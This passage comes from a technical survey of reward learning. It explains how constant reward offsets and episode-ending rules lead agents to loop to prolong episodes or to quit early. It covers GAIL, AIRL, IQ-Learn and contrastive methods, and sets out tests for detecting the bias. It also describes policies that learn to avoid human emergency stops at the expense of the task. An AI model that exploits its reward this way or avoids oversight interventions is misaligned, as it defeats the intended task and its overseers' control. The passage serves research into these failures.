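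This model can also be sensitive to a constant offset, which adds more to the expected future reward of a policy that will run for longer. In their robot experiments, Assmus and colleagues counted the same number of future steps for both segments to keep the comparison fair, even when one segment came from earlier in an episode. A program made the choices in those experiments according to the assumed model, so the results do not show how people judge.

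Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model does not separate what people want from what they believe. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The person therefore prefers a segment in which the robot moves left. A learning system that is given the grid's true layout, and is built on the assumption that the person knows it too, will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

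Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, the partial return plus the person's own estimate of the reward still to come from the segment's last state. The learning system fits this estimate separately from the reward, so the mistaken belief ends up in the estimate and the reward stays correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of how people choose.

However, fitting the estimate separately makes the constant harder to detect. In the regret model, changing the constant also changes V\*, which makes the constant detectable. In the bootstrapped model, the estimate need not change with the reward, so a constant cancels between segments of equal length, as it does under partial return. Marklund and Van Roy allow segments of different lengths, which determines the constant, but any preference for length itself then enters the reward as before. Their guarantee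 concerns preferences over futures that never end, where a constant is harmless.

In the most direct tests on people, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer them toward either the regret model or the partial return model. Three comparison groups received no steering and saw deterministic versions of the game. A rule that always picks the segment with lower regret predicted 69% to 73% of these groups' choices, compared with 54% to 60% for a rule based on partial return. In a fourth such group, from an experiment with a different question, the regret rule predicted only 56% of choices and the partial return rule 49%.

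Training people to calculate regret raised the regret rule's accuracy from 69% to 75% in the game they trained on. In a new game with different rewards, the rule's accuracy was 73% with or without that training, whereas training people in partial return raised the partial return rule's accuracy from 60% to 86%. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out, and note that people already followed regret fairly closely without training. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" did not help significantly. Most of these groups had only nine or ten people.

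These results are good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a segment, but weaker evidence that they compare the segment with the best possible behaviour. In games without randomness, when two segments start in the same state, regret ranks them the same way as the change in expected return from a segment's start to its end. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separated the two measures by adding tunnels with random exits. In the group that was not steered, the change in expected return predicted 68% of choices and regret predicted 66%, which is too close to favour either.

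The regret model is also harder to use. V\* depends on the reward, so recomputing it every time training adjusts the reward model takes a lot of computation. In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues approximated it with a stock of policies prepared in advance, for a reward with only six features. They also deliberately fitted each model to simulated choices generated by the other, and the regret model gave worse results on partial-return choices than the partial-return model did on regret choices. A designer who relies on regret to fix the constant therefore risks worse results if people judge some other way.

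## Survival bias and termination bias in learning from demonstrations

Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the constant added to a learned reward at each step. In adversarial imitation, this constant depends largely on the formula that converts the classifier's output into a reward. A designer who picks a formula because it trains smoothly also decides, often without noticing, whether the agent gains by prolonging its episodes or by ending them early.

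### Three formulas for one classifier

Adding the two common rewards, the positive −log(1 − D) and the negative log D, gives a mixed form,

log D − log(1 − D),

which can take either sign. It is the logarithm of the odds that a state-action pair came from the expert, so it is positive when the classifier leans toward the expert and negative when it leans toward the learner. Fu and colleagues used it in 2017 in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL.

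| D | Positive form, −log(1 − D) | Negative form, log D | Mixed form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | −2.303 | −2.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 | −0.105 | 2.197 |

All three rewards rise with D, so they rank any two state-action pairs in the same order. They differ in how a pair's reward compares with zero, the reward the agent implicitly receives after termination.

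Suppose the classifier has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every pair. The reward at each step is then +0.693, −0.693 or 0, depending on its form. By the general result on offsets, at γ = 0.99 the positive form is equivalent to a penalty of 69.3 for ending the episode, and the negative form to a bonus of 69.3. The agent therefore learns to prolong episodes under the positive form and to end them early under the negative form, although neither reward contains any information about the expert.

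*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) explains that maximising each form of the reward minimises a particular measure of the difference between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. This measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the positive form and the KL divergence for the mixed form. These derivations make the forms look interchangeable, but they assume that all episodes have the same length, which is false in any variable-horizon task. Papers also differ in notation. Some, including the original GAIL paper, use D for the probability that a pair came from the learner, so a formula copied from one paper into another's code can reward the agent for failing to imitate.

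### A detour that beats the expert's route

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. From state 1 the agent can only move to state 2. From state 2 it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to state 1. The expert goes straight from 1 to 2 to the goal. A learner might instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal.

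A fully trained classifier compares how often the expert and the learner make each move. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so D = 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the learner's, so D = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D = 0 for that move. In natural logarithms, the positive form gives 0.693 for moving from 1 to 2, 1.099 for reaching the goal and 0 for stepping back. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

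expert's route: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 ≈ 1.78

detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 ≈ 2.44.

Stepping back gives no reward, but it lets the agent collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 a second time. It also delays the final reward by two steps, which reduces its discounted value by about 2%. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for the first move were less than (1 − γ²)/γ, or about 0.022, times the reward for the last. The actual ratio is roughly 30 times larger. With these rewards, the expert's route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

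The paper gives the two rewards as about 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same positive number, so the returns become about 0.77 and 1.06, and the detour still has the higher return.

Perfect imitation does not fix the problem either. If the learner copies the expert exactly, D is 0.5 for both of the expert's moves. The expert's route then returns 1.38, while the detour would return 2.05 if stepping back still gave no reward, so the reward pulls the learner away from the behaviour it has just learned. In practice, the classifier keeps changing during training, which can work against looping. If the learner never reached the goal, the classifier would come to treat the move to the goal as a sure sign of the expert, and the reward for that move would rise.

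Jena and colleagues derive a more general condition. They assume a perfect classifier that gives a fixed reward R for the expert's action in each state and nothing for any other action. The agent follows the expert until one step before the end, then alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one. With discount factor γ, the return from that point is γR/(1 − γ²) for looping and R for finishing. Looping earns more whenever γ is above 0.618, and about 50 times as much at γ = 0.99.

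The negative form works in both examples because every extra step adds a penalty, and a step the expert never takes adds a large one. It fails when the episode can end in a way the expert avoids. Suppose state 1 also contains a trapdoor that ends the episode. With an untrained classifier, the penalty is 0.69 for jumping through it and about 1.38 for the expert's two steps, so the agent jumps. Training the classifier helps only once the penalty for the jump exceeds the total penalty for the rest of the route.

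### Learning without demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues showed that the reward formula alone can produce a decent score on Hopper, without any demonstrations. They fixed D at 0.5 and trained an agent with the positive form, so it received the same positive reward at every step until it fell. By the task's hand-written reward, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state. A decent score on Hopper is therefore poor evidence that a method has learned anything from its demonstrations.

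The same formula failed on two tasks with a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm had to touch a chosen block as quickly as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations using virtual-reality headsets and a hand controller. The agent did not learn to imitate the demonstrations with the positive form alone, but it learned quickly once Kostrikov and colleagues also used the classifier to set a reward for the time after an episode ended.

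Jena and colleagues fixed the classifier in the same way in small grid worlds and found the opposite bias. With the negative form, an untrained classifier was enough to solve a world where only reaching the goal ended the episode. In another world, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. The agent succeeded in 38% of test runs, compared with the 25% expected from picking a door at random. In a third world, the agent had to open a red door before a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still closed, and the agent never succeeded. With the positive form, the agent failed in all five worlds they tried when the classifier was untrained.

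The mixed form avoids both biases when D is 0.5, but D is rarely 0.5 early in training. The learner behaves so unlike the expert that the classifier easily tells them apart, which makes most of the learner's rewards negative. If D is typically 0.1, each step gives a reward of about −2.2, and ending the episode avoids about 220 in discounted penalties at γ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners often end their episodes early to escape these penalties, before they have learned to imitate the expert.

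### What the standard benchmarks measure

Orsini and colleagues tested how much these biases affect published results. They built one program that could reproduce most adversarial imitation methods, varied more than 50 design choices at random, and trained over 500,000 agents on ten simulated robot tasks. In five of the tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops the pen it is holding, so episode length correlates with better behaviour.

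On these five tasks, the positive form did much better than the others as long as the absorbing state had its usual reward of zero. When the classifier also set the absorbing state's reward, the advantage disappeared. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the learning had come from the bias rather than from imitation, and they call explicit handling of the absorbing state "crucial" where episode length varies. The finding does not depend on one badly tuned method, because they compared settings near the top of each range of results, roughly what a designer would get by trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best.

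The positive form did best on two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. Survival bias cannot explain this, because the learner's episodes in those tasks always last 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the Jensen-Shannon divergence suits human data better because it never penalizes a mismatch infinitely, and a robot with fixed-length episodes may be unable to match a person's timing exactly.

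*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six tasks and reached a different conclusion. The positive form worked on all six tasks, while the supposedly unbiased mixed form failed on three. The table gives normalised scores for GAIL with five demonstrations, where a score near 1 means successful imitation.

| Task | Can a fall or bad position end the episode? | Positive | Negative | Mixed |
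| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Wang infers that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagine and that the bias toward ending early is much more common. The results support the claim about ending early. As the theory predicts, all three forms succeed in the two tasks where the agent cannot change the episode's length, and only the positive form succeeds reliably where falling ends the episode. But the results provide little evidence about how common survival bias is. Only BipedalWalker can end in success, and the robot has to stay upright for a long time to get there. None of the six tasks resembles touching a block, where an agent with survival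 bias would fail.

A positive reward can be too high even in tasks that favour staying up. Wang also tried e raised to the power D, which gives at least 1 per step however badly the agent imitates. This reward failed on Ant and scored only 0.24 on Walker2d and 0.56 on Hopper, whereas using D itself worked as well as the usual positive form. Results also depend on the learning algorithm. On BipedalWalker, the mixed form did poorly with PPO, as in the table, but very well with TD3.

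### Learning a reward for the time after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues' correction removes the assumption that the absorbing state is worth zero. Their program adds one number to the description of every state, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else. In the absorbing state, all the other numbers are 0. Whenever an episode terminates, in the demonstrations or in the learner's own practice, the program records a move into the absorbing state followed by a move from that state to itself. The classifier then judges these moves like any others, and the return from the last step T becomes

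R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ × r(s_a)/(1 − γ),

where r(s_a) is the learned reward for each step in the absorbing state. If the expert finishes its episodes and the learner does not, the absorbing state is typical of the expert and gets a high reward. If the learner keeps falling and the expert doesn't, it gets a low one. Once the two behave alike, D is 0.5 before and after the end, so an episode's length no longer affects how often the agent receives the constant.

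In the three-state example, a learner that matched the expert would receive a reward of 0.693 at every step forever, including after reaching the goal. Stepping back would lose one of those rewards and gain nothing, so the expert's route would have the higher return. Orsini and colleagues say the technique encourages episodes about as long as the expert's. It therefore also reproduces any unnecessary delays in the expert's demonstrations.

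In Kostrikov and colleagues' experiments, calculating the absorbing state's value directly from the formula was much less stable than letting the learning algorithm estimate it from the recorded moves. Direct calculation works better when the absorbing state's reward does not change during training. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) studies methods that learn Q, the expected return from taking an action in a state, without a separate reward model. The reward is whatever makes Q consistent from one step to the next. The paper shows that a common version of this approach amounts to reinforcement learning with one fixed reward for the expert's moves and a lower one for the learner's, for example +1 and −1.

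IQ-Learn, the leading method of this kind at the time, assigned the absorbing state a value of zero. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a learner would lose 1 by ending its episode at once and up to 100 by continuing. LS-IQ instead values the absorbing state at r/(1 − γ), which is −100 for the learner's episodes and +100 for the expert's. In a test task, a moving point had to reach a green area, and entering a red area ended the episode. The expert never entered the red area. The corrected method reached the green area consistently, but IQ-Learn did not. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect that the same bias explains IQ-Learn's weak results on two walking robots. *RAPID* (2025) has since used LS-IQ, including its handling of absorbing states, to train drones to navigate by camera.

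The method uses a single absorbing state for all endings, so it assumes that how an episode ended does not matter. Jena and colleagues point out that breaking a glass and picking it up can both end an episode, and the agent collects the same reward after either one. This reward can make up most of the return. If an episode lasts ten steps and every step, including those after the end, gives the same reward, about 90% of the return at γ = 0.99 comes after the end. They also object that the method requires access to the environment's code and that the classifier has more to learn, which slowed training in their own version. Even with the correction, the rule for ending an episode can leak information about the task.

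*DO-IQS* (Kuchko, 2025) learns two functions, one for the gain from continuing in a given state and one for the gain from stopping there, so different endings can have different values. The agent stops when stopping now is worth at least as much as continuing and then behaving optimally. The method's weakness is that it has little data on stopping, since each demonstration contains only one decision to stop. Twenty demonstrations of 100 steps contain 20 decisions to stop and 1,980 to continue. Kuchko partly compensates by showing the learning algorithm the decisions to stop more often.

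### Rewards that take both signs

Jena and colleagues propose leaving the absorbing state at zero and using what they call *neutral reward functions*, which can be positive or negative. Their example is the mixed form. They again assume a perfect classifier, so the reward is now R for the expert's action and −R for any other. An agent that loops before the last step receives −R, then R, then −R, and so on, for a discounted total of −R/(1 + γ), whereas finishing earns R. Quitting early through a wrong action earns −R and forfeits the positive rewards still ahead. Under this assumption, neither looping nor quitting earns more than the expert's route, whatever the value of γ.

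The experiments used five grid worlds with 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. Episodes in the first two worlds can end only in success. In the other three, the agent can also end the episode by opening the wrong door, opening the doors in the wrong order, or touching lava.

| Success rate | Empty room | Key and locked door | Four doors | Red door, then blue | Room with lava |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
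| Positive form | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative form | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Mixed form | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The positive form clearly failed, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. The ranking of the other three is less certain, because each figure comes from only three training runs with 20 test episodes per run, and the mixed form did only modestly better than the negative form. With four doors, the absorbing-state method did about as well as picking a door at random, which fits the objection that it cannot tell one ending from another. But Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which used a different learning algorithm from the original.

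The mixed form probably succeeds here and fails in Wang's walking tasks because an untrained agent can end an episode more easily in the walking tasks. In a grid world, it has to find a door or a goal to end the episode. An untrained walking robot falls within moments, while the classifier still gives it large penalties, and training then reinforces the fall. Jena and colleagues' proof does not cover this stage, because it assumes the agent can already earn positive rewards by choosing the expert's actions. The mixed form is neutral on average only when the agent imitates well enough to get both positive and negative rewards.

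### Keeping the reward below zero

If an episode can end only in success, a designer can use termination bias deliberately. Coherent imitation learning, which Watson and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a reward that comes from a policy instead of a classifier. It first trains a policy π by behavioural cloning and then uses the reward

r(s, a) = α [log π(a | s) − log p(a | s)],

where p is a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random and α sets the scale. An action that the expert often took in a familiar state has a positive reward, and an action the expert avoided there has a negative one. The policy is built to fall back on random choice in unfamiliar states, so the reward there is zero.

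In a task that ends in success, positive rewards for familiar actions would encourage the agent to keep collecting them instead of finishing. The method therefore subtracts the largest possible reward from the reward at every step, so a range of −1 to 2 becomes −3 to 0. The expert's most typical actions then earn close to 0, unfamiliar states earn −2 per step, and finishing the task prevents further penalties.

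Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, used this reward to improve pi-0.5, a large robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence. Instead of calculating a theoretical upper bound for the reward, as the original method did, they subtracted the highest reward found in the demonstrations and capped the result at zero. Their method matched or improved the model's median success rate on all six simulated tasks. The rate rose from 14% to 92% on threading, but only from 22% to 27% on a long assembly task. A real robot arm learned to push a cube along a track with almost no failures after about 28 minutes of practice. These results are for the whole method and do not isolate the effect of the subtraction.

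The subtraction is safe only if the agent cannot end the episode by failing. This condition holds in Scherer and colleagues' simulated tasks because only a success signal leads to the absorbing state. If dropping the cube also ended the episode, the same reward would favour dropping it whenever the agent expected a large enough total penalty from continuing. Without the subtraction, the reward is a potential-based shaping of the true reward, which supports the claim that both have the same best policies. That guarantee does not cover a constant subtracted at every step before termination.

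### Treating a stop as a cut-off

When an episode ends for reasons outside the task, the simplest correction is to treat the end as truncation. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) deals with policies that learn from a human expert who triggers an emergency stop when something goes wrong. Training starts from an existing policy and adds a reward based on those stops, along with a term that keeps the new policy close to the old one.

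In one experiment, the researchers set the additional reward to zero and treated each emergency stop as a termination. The policy still learned to avoid stops at the expense of everything else, drifting from the original policy until its success rate collapsed. The reward had no term for stops, but each stop made the agent lose all the rewards it could have collected later, and that loss outweighed the other terms. The researchers therefore end the episode at the stop but have the learning algorithm count the estimated value of the next state, as it would after a time limit.

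This correction assumes that the task could have continued. After a real failure, such as a broken glass, the correction would credit the agent with future rewards that were no longer available, and the agent would have too little reason to avoid the failure.

### When a learned objective leaves out survival

A learned objective can also contain too little information about survival. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found this error in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to reach any goal it is given, without demonstrations or a hand-written reward. The method pairs a state and action from the agent's past practice with a state reached later in the same episode, which it treats as a goal the action helped to reach. A model learns to score these pairs above random ones, and the policy chooses actions with high scores for the current goal.

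The program picks the later state at random, with a probability of (1 − γ)γ^(h−1) for the state h steps ahead, so nearer states are likelier. If the agent crashes after L more steps, only a share

Z = 1 − γᴸ

of this probability falls before the crash. Li and colleagues call the share *survival mass*. At γ = 0.99 it is about 0.10 for an agent that crashes after 10 steps and 0.63 for one that lasts 100. The standard method picks only states from before the crash and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The two episodes then count equally as evidence of success, although the true value of the shorter one is much lower. An agent that races to its goal and falls over there looks as good as one that arrives and stays upright.

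The correction weights each training example in proportion to its episode's survival mass. It also adds log Z to each action's score when the policy chooses an action. A small network estimates Z from whether past episodes survived to a randomly chosen time. If two actions lead to similar goals, one followed by 100 steps of survival thus scores about 1.9 higher than one followed by 10.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The corrected agents survived longer on average and spent more time at the goal in every task. A four-legged robot's time at the goal rose from 277 steps to 684, and a humanoid's from 22 to 266. But in five tasks, the corrected agents reached the goal at least once in fewer episodes than the uncorrected agents did. Separate tests of the correction's two parts showed that most of the improvement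 came from log Z. On the same humanoid task, but with smaller neural networks, the humanoid spent 14 steps at the goal with the standard method, 28 with reweighted training alone, 289 with log Z alone, and 297 with both.

Li and colleagues considered treating failure as an absorbing state, which would also have kept the missing information. They rejected this because failure is not a goal anyone would give the agent, and because so many actions lead to it that the comparison with random pairs would need special treatment.

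The derivation fixes the weight on log Z at 1, so that the score matches the value of reaching the goal and staying there. When Li and colleagues raised the weight to 5, the agents generally survived longer, but the effect on reaching goals varied by task. At that weight, the score rewards survival by more than survival contributes to the goal, which is survival bias.

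## Testing whether a learned reward tracks more than episode length

The rule that ends an episode can account for part of an agent's score, as with the untrained classifier on Hopper. A test of a learned reward therefore has to separate the effect of that rule from the effect of the reward.

### How the end of an episode gives the task away

The programmer of a simulated task decides when its episodes end, usually at success or failure. This speeds up ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent spends less time in situations where its actions no longer matter. In reward learning, however, the agent is supposed to learn the task from demonstrations or comparisons, and the end condition already reveals part of it. In CartPole and MountainCar, only the sign of the reward is left to learn.

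Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, showed that the leak also occurs in mazes that the agent sees only as images. Dsouza trained the classifier in an observation-only version of GAIL without the expert's data, so it gave the same negative reward to everything. An agent trained with this classifier quickly learned to reach the goal, while the version that used demonstrations failed, perhaps because matching the expert interfered with the leaked signal. In a grid where touching lava also ended the episode, the agent without demonstrations did not learn the task, because ending the episode quickly no longer meant reaching the goal.

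Learning a reward for the absorbing state corrects the bias toward long or short episodes, but the end condition still leaks information about the task. According to the imitation library's documentation, the correction only lets all methods exploit this leak equally. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but a high score is still weak evidence of how well a method would do on tasks without such a helpful end condition.

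### Fixed episode lengths

The usual remedy is a *fixed-horizon* task, in which every episode lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such tasks to train simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They removed all variable-length episodes, calling termination conditions a "subtle source of supervision". When a robot fell over, the episode continued and the robot incurred a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. When an Atari game was lost, the program restarted it without signalling the loss to the agent, which experienced one continuous episode.

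Hiding the episode endings also made it safe to shift the learned rewards to an average of zero, a step taken because the comparisons left the position of the rewards "underdetermined". *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also hid the endings, and it blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent could not read the reward from it.

The imitation library made the practice a default. Training GAIL, AIRL or a preference-comparison method in a variable-horizon task raises an error unless the user sets `allow_variable_horizon`. Behavioural cloning is exempt, as is DAgger, a related method in which an expert supplies the right actions while the learner practises. Both learn from single transitions, so they cannot exploit an episode's length.

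The documentation lists three situations where the override may be appropriate: a researcher wants to study the bias itself, a programmer wants to check that the code still runs, or the end condition is trivial and the target behaviour is complex. An example of the third is an episode that ends when a robot falls over, when the task is to solve a Rubik's cube. Knowing that falling is bad helps a little, but the robot still has to learn most of the task.

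Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) tested the methods in their *imitation* library on walking robots whose episodes continue after a fall. The table gives each method's average return over five training runs, measured with the tasks' hand-written rewards.

| | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | −60 | −22 | −356 |
| Expert | 2,631 | 2,673 | 2,408 |
| GAIL | 2,671 | 2,643 | 2,126 |
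| AIRL | 2,675 | 722 | −110 |

An agent could learn nothing from a constant reward here, because every policy would earn the same return. GAIL still performed nearly as well as the expert on all three robots, so it can learn much more from demonstrations than how to stay upright. AIRL's failures do not show that its earlier successes came from the leak, because the original AIRL experiments used a custom version of Ant and did not include Walker.

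### Small tasks that expose the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a set of small tasks that each test one property of a learning method. One task offers a safe route to the goal and a shortcut with a 50% chance of disaster. Another hides the agent's position among 20 random numbers, and a third starts the agent somewhere the demonstrations didn't cover. The tasks run quickly enough to repeat each test 15 times, and a failure has few possible causes.

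EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− are a pair of tasks that test for survival and termination bias. Each has three states. Every action in the first state leads to the second, where the agent can either go back or move on to the third, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after ten steps. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the best policy is to go back and forth between the first two states until time runs out. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so the best policy is to move to the third state as soon as possible. The tasks are otherwise identical, so a method that always favours long episodes, or always favours short ones, passes only one of them.

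All three implementations of GAIL that Freire and colleagues tried had such a bias. Two of them, from the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−. The third, based on code by Justin Fu, did the opposite. The result of a published comparison with GAIL can therefore depend on which implementation the researchers used.

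The preference-comparison method matched the expert in some runs and did no better than random in others. Every step in a task has the same reward, so all segments of equal length tie, and the comparisons provide no signal for changing the reward model's random initial values. Whether the agent stayed or left depended on those values. These results show the effect of the undetermined constant in about the simplest setting where it can occur.

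### Checking one reward model

DERAIL tests a method on toy problems, but a designer usually has one reward model for one task. The easiest first step is to measure what an agent achieves without a learned reward, by training one agent with a constant reward of +1 per step and another with −1. The size of the constant does not matter in principle, since it only rescales the reward. If an agent trained on the learned reward does not clearly outperform the better of these two, the learned reward may have added nothing beyond the effect of the end condition.

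*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) reports half of this check. The method copies a demonstrator, adds random noise to the copy's actions, and learns a reward by assuming that noisier play is worse. In many games noisier play also ends sooner, so the learned reward could have been little more than a bonus for staying alive. The researchers therefore trained another agent on a reward of +1 per step, and the agent trained on the learned reward did better in six of seven Atari games. The exception was Pong, where the agent trained on the learned reward had also failed to beat the best demonstration.

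A learned reward may still leak episode length even when a constant reward fails to train the agent. Dsouza tried several constant rewards, and none worked in mazes that the agent with the crippled classifier could solve, although in theory a constant should have worked too. An untrained reward model, or one trained without the human data, would be a useful third baseline.

Next, the designer can add a constant to the learned reward at every step before termination, retrain the agent and see whether it behaves differently. If an arm that used to touch the block starts to hover after a shift of 0.1, its earlier success depended on the constant offset the reward happened to have. This dependence is a fault if the data could not have determined the constant, as with comparisons of equal-length segments. Otherwise it may not be, since a large enough shift would change the best behaviour under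 the true reward too. In a fixed-horizon version of the task, the shift should make no difference, so any change there points to a problem with the learning algorithm.

A designer can test a reward model without retraining it by measuring how much of the variation in learned return across recorded episodes comes from length. Suppose four episodes last 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps and have true returns of 200, 600, 600 and 1,200. A constant reward of +1 per step gives returns equal to the lengths, and these have a correlation of 0.94 with the true returns even though the reward treats every step the same. The designer should therefore compare the model's correlation with the one obtained from length alone. Comparing average rewards per step also helps. In this example the true averages are 2, 3, 2 and 3, while the constant reward averages 1 in every episode.

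Training a policy on the learned reward in a fixed-horizon version of the environment tests whether the reward still works when the agent cannot affect episode length. If the policy succeeds, that is good evidence that the reward captures more than a preference for long or short episodes. Failure is harder to interpret, because a robot that continues after a fall spends time in positions that may be absent from the reward model's training data.

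Endless behaviour can also come from a reward model that has learned only part of the true reward. When Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely. The program hid the end of each game, so the agent had no termination to avoid.

The designer can also compare episodes of the same length but different quality, as audits of language reward models do with texts. A constant per-step reward gives such episodes equal returns, so it cannot rank them correctly. But a reward can pass this check and still favour delay. Suppose an arm receives 0.5 per step for moving like the demonstrator and 10 for touching a block. This reward may correctly rank smooth movements above clumsy ones. But at γ = 0.99, touching the block immediately gives a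 return of 10, while hovering for 50 steps first gives about 25.8. To detect this problem, the designer needs to compare the same behaviour with and without the delay.

### Quality measures that ignore the constant

Developers often judge a reward model by its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the option people preferred higher. If the compared segments are the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally and leaves the accuracy unchanged. The grid-world reward of −1 per step therefore has the same accuracy as that reward with 2 added per step.

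If the true reward is available, as in a simulated benchmark, the designer can compare the two functions directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a widely used measure for this, the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC). It first puts each reward into a standard form that removes potential-based shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

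Here E is the average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition. Adding c to every reward changes the standard form by c + γc − c − γc = 0, and a constant would not affect the correlation anyway.

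EPIC ignores a constant added to the reward because Gleave and colleagues assume a discounted task that never ends, where adding a constant leaves the best policies unchanged. Their definition has no separate term for terminal states. An episodic task fits the assumption only if the constant is also added in the absorbing state. In practice, the learning algorithm sets the reward there to zero, and this zero is not part of the learned function that EPIC examines. EPIC therefore assigns a distance of zero to the two grid-world rewards, even though they have opposite effects.

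They also prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The proof requires the sample to cover every transition that the best policies make at any time, including after an episode ends. Recordings normally omit these later transitions, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

A designer can make the offset affect the EPIC distance by adding the absorbing state to the data and fixing both rewards at zero there. The offset then contributes γc less to the standard form for a move into the absorbing state than for any other move. But such moves are rare. Suppose one recorded move in 1,000 ends an episode, the standard-form rewards without the offset have a standard deviation of 1, and their size is unrelated to whether a move ends the episode. An offset of 0.1 then produces an EPIC distance of only about 0.0016, although at γ = 0.99 it amounts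 to a penalty of 10 for ending the episode. In their maze experiments, Gleave and colleagues measured distances of 0.026 to 0.036 for a learned reward that trained agents almost as well as the true one, so a distance of 0.0016 would give an evaluator no reason to worry.

They also tried correlating the returns of whole episodes. When episode lengths vary, this correlation changes if a constant offset is added to the reward at each step. But where longer episodes are usually better, a positive offset can raise the correlation, and potential-based shaping can distort it if episodes start in different states.

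Later criticism of EPIC has focused on other weaknesses. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those they were trained on, where the rewards are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's kind is "sound", so a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the difference between the best and worst possible returns. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still counts constant shifts among the "policy-preserving transformations", although a constant shift can change the optimal policy when an agent can end its episode.

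### What a fixed length leaves out

Most real tasks end, so fully learning a task includes learning when to finish. Dsouza points out that in fixed-horizon versions of goal-reaching tasks, the agent can still take all its usual actions after reaching the goal, and it is unclear which is best. Replacing termination with a learned penalty, as Christiano and colleagues did, works well when the episode would have ended because the agent fell, but it gives less guidance for tasks that should stop once the work is done.

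Fixing episode length can also hide the fault the test is meant to find. If every episode of EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− lasted ten steps, all policies would earn the same return, and the biases of the GAIL implementations would not show in the results. A reward model with a large positive offset could do well in every fixed-horizon test, then make a robot hover instead of making contact in a task that ends on contact.

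The fixed-horizon version is therefore the better test of whether a reward distinguishes good behaviour from bad, but only a version with real endings can show whether the agent finishes when it should. If finishing is part of the task, the designer needs both. According to the imitation library's documentation, researchers who keep an informative end condition should disclose it prominently.

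## Length bias in language reward models

A language model controls the length of its answer, just as the hovering arm controls the length of its episode. But the reward model gives the whole answer a single score, so adding a constant to that score has no effect. The problem arises when the score rises or falls with length even though quality stays the same.

### Measuring the effect of length

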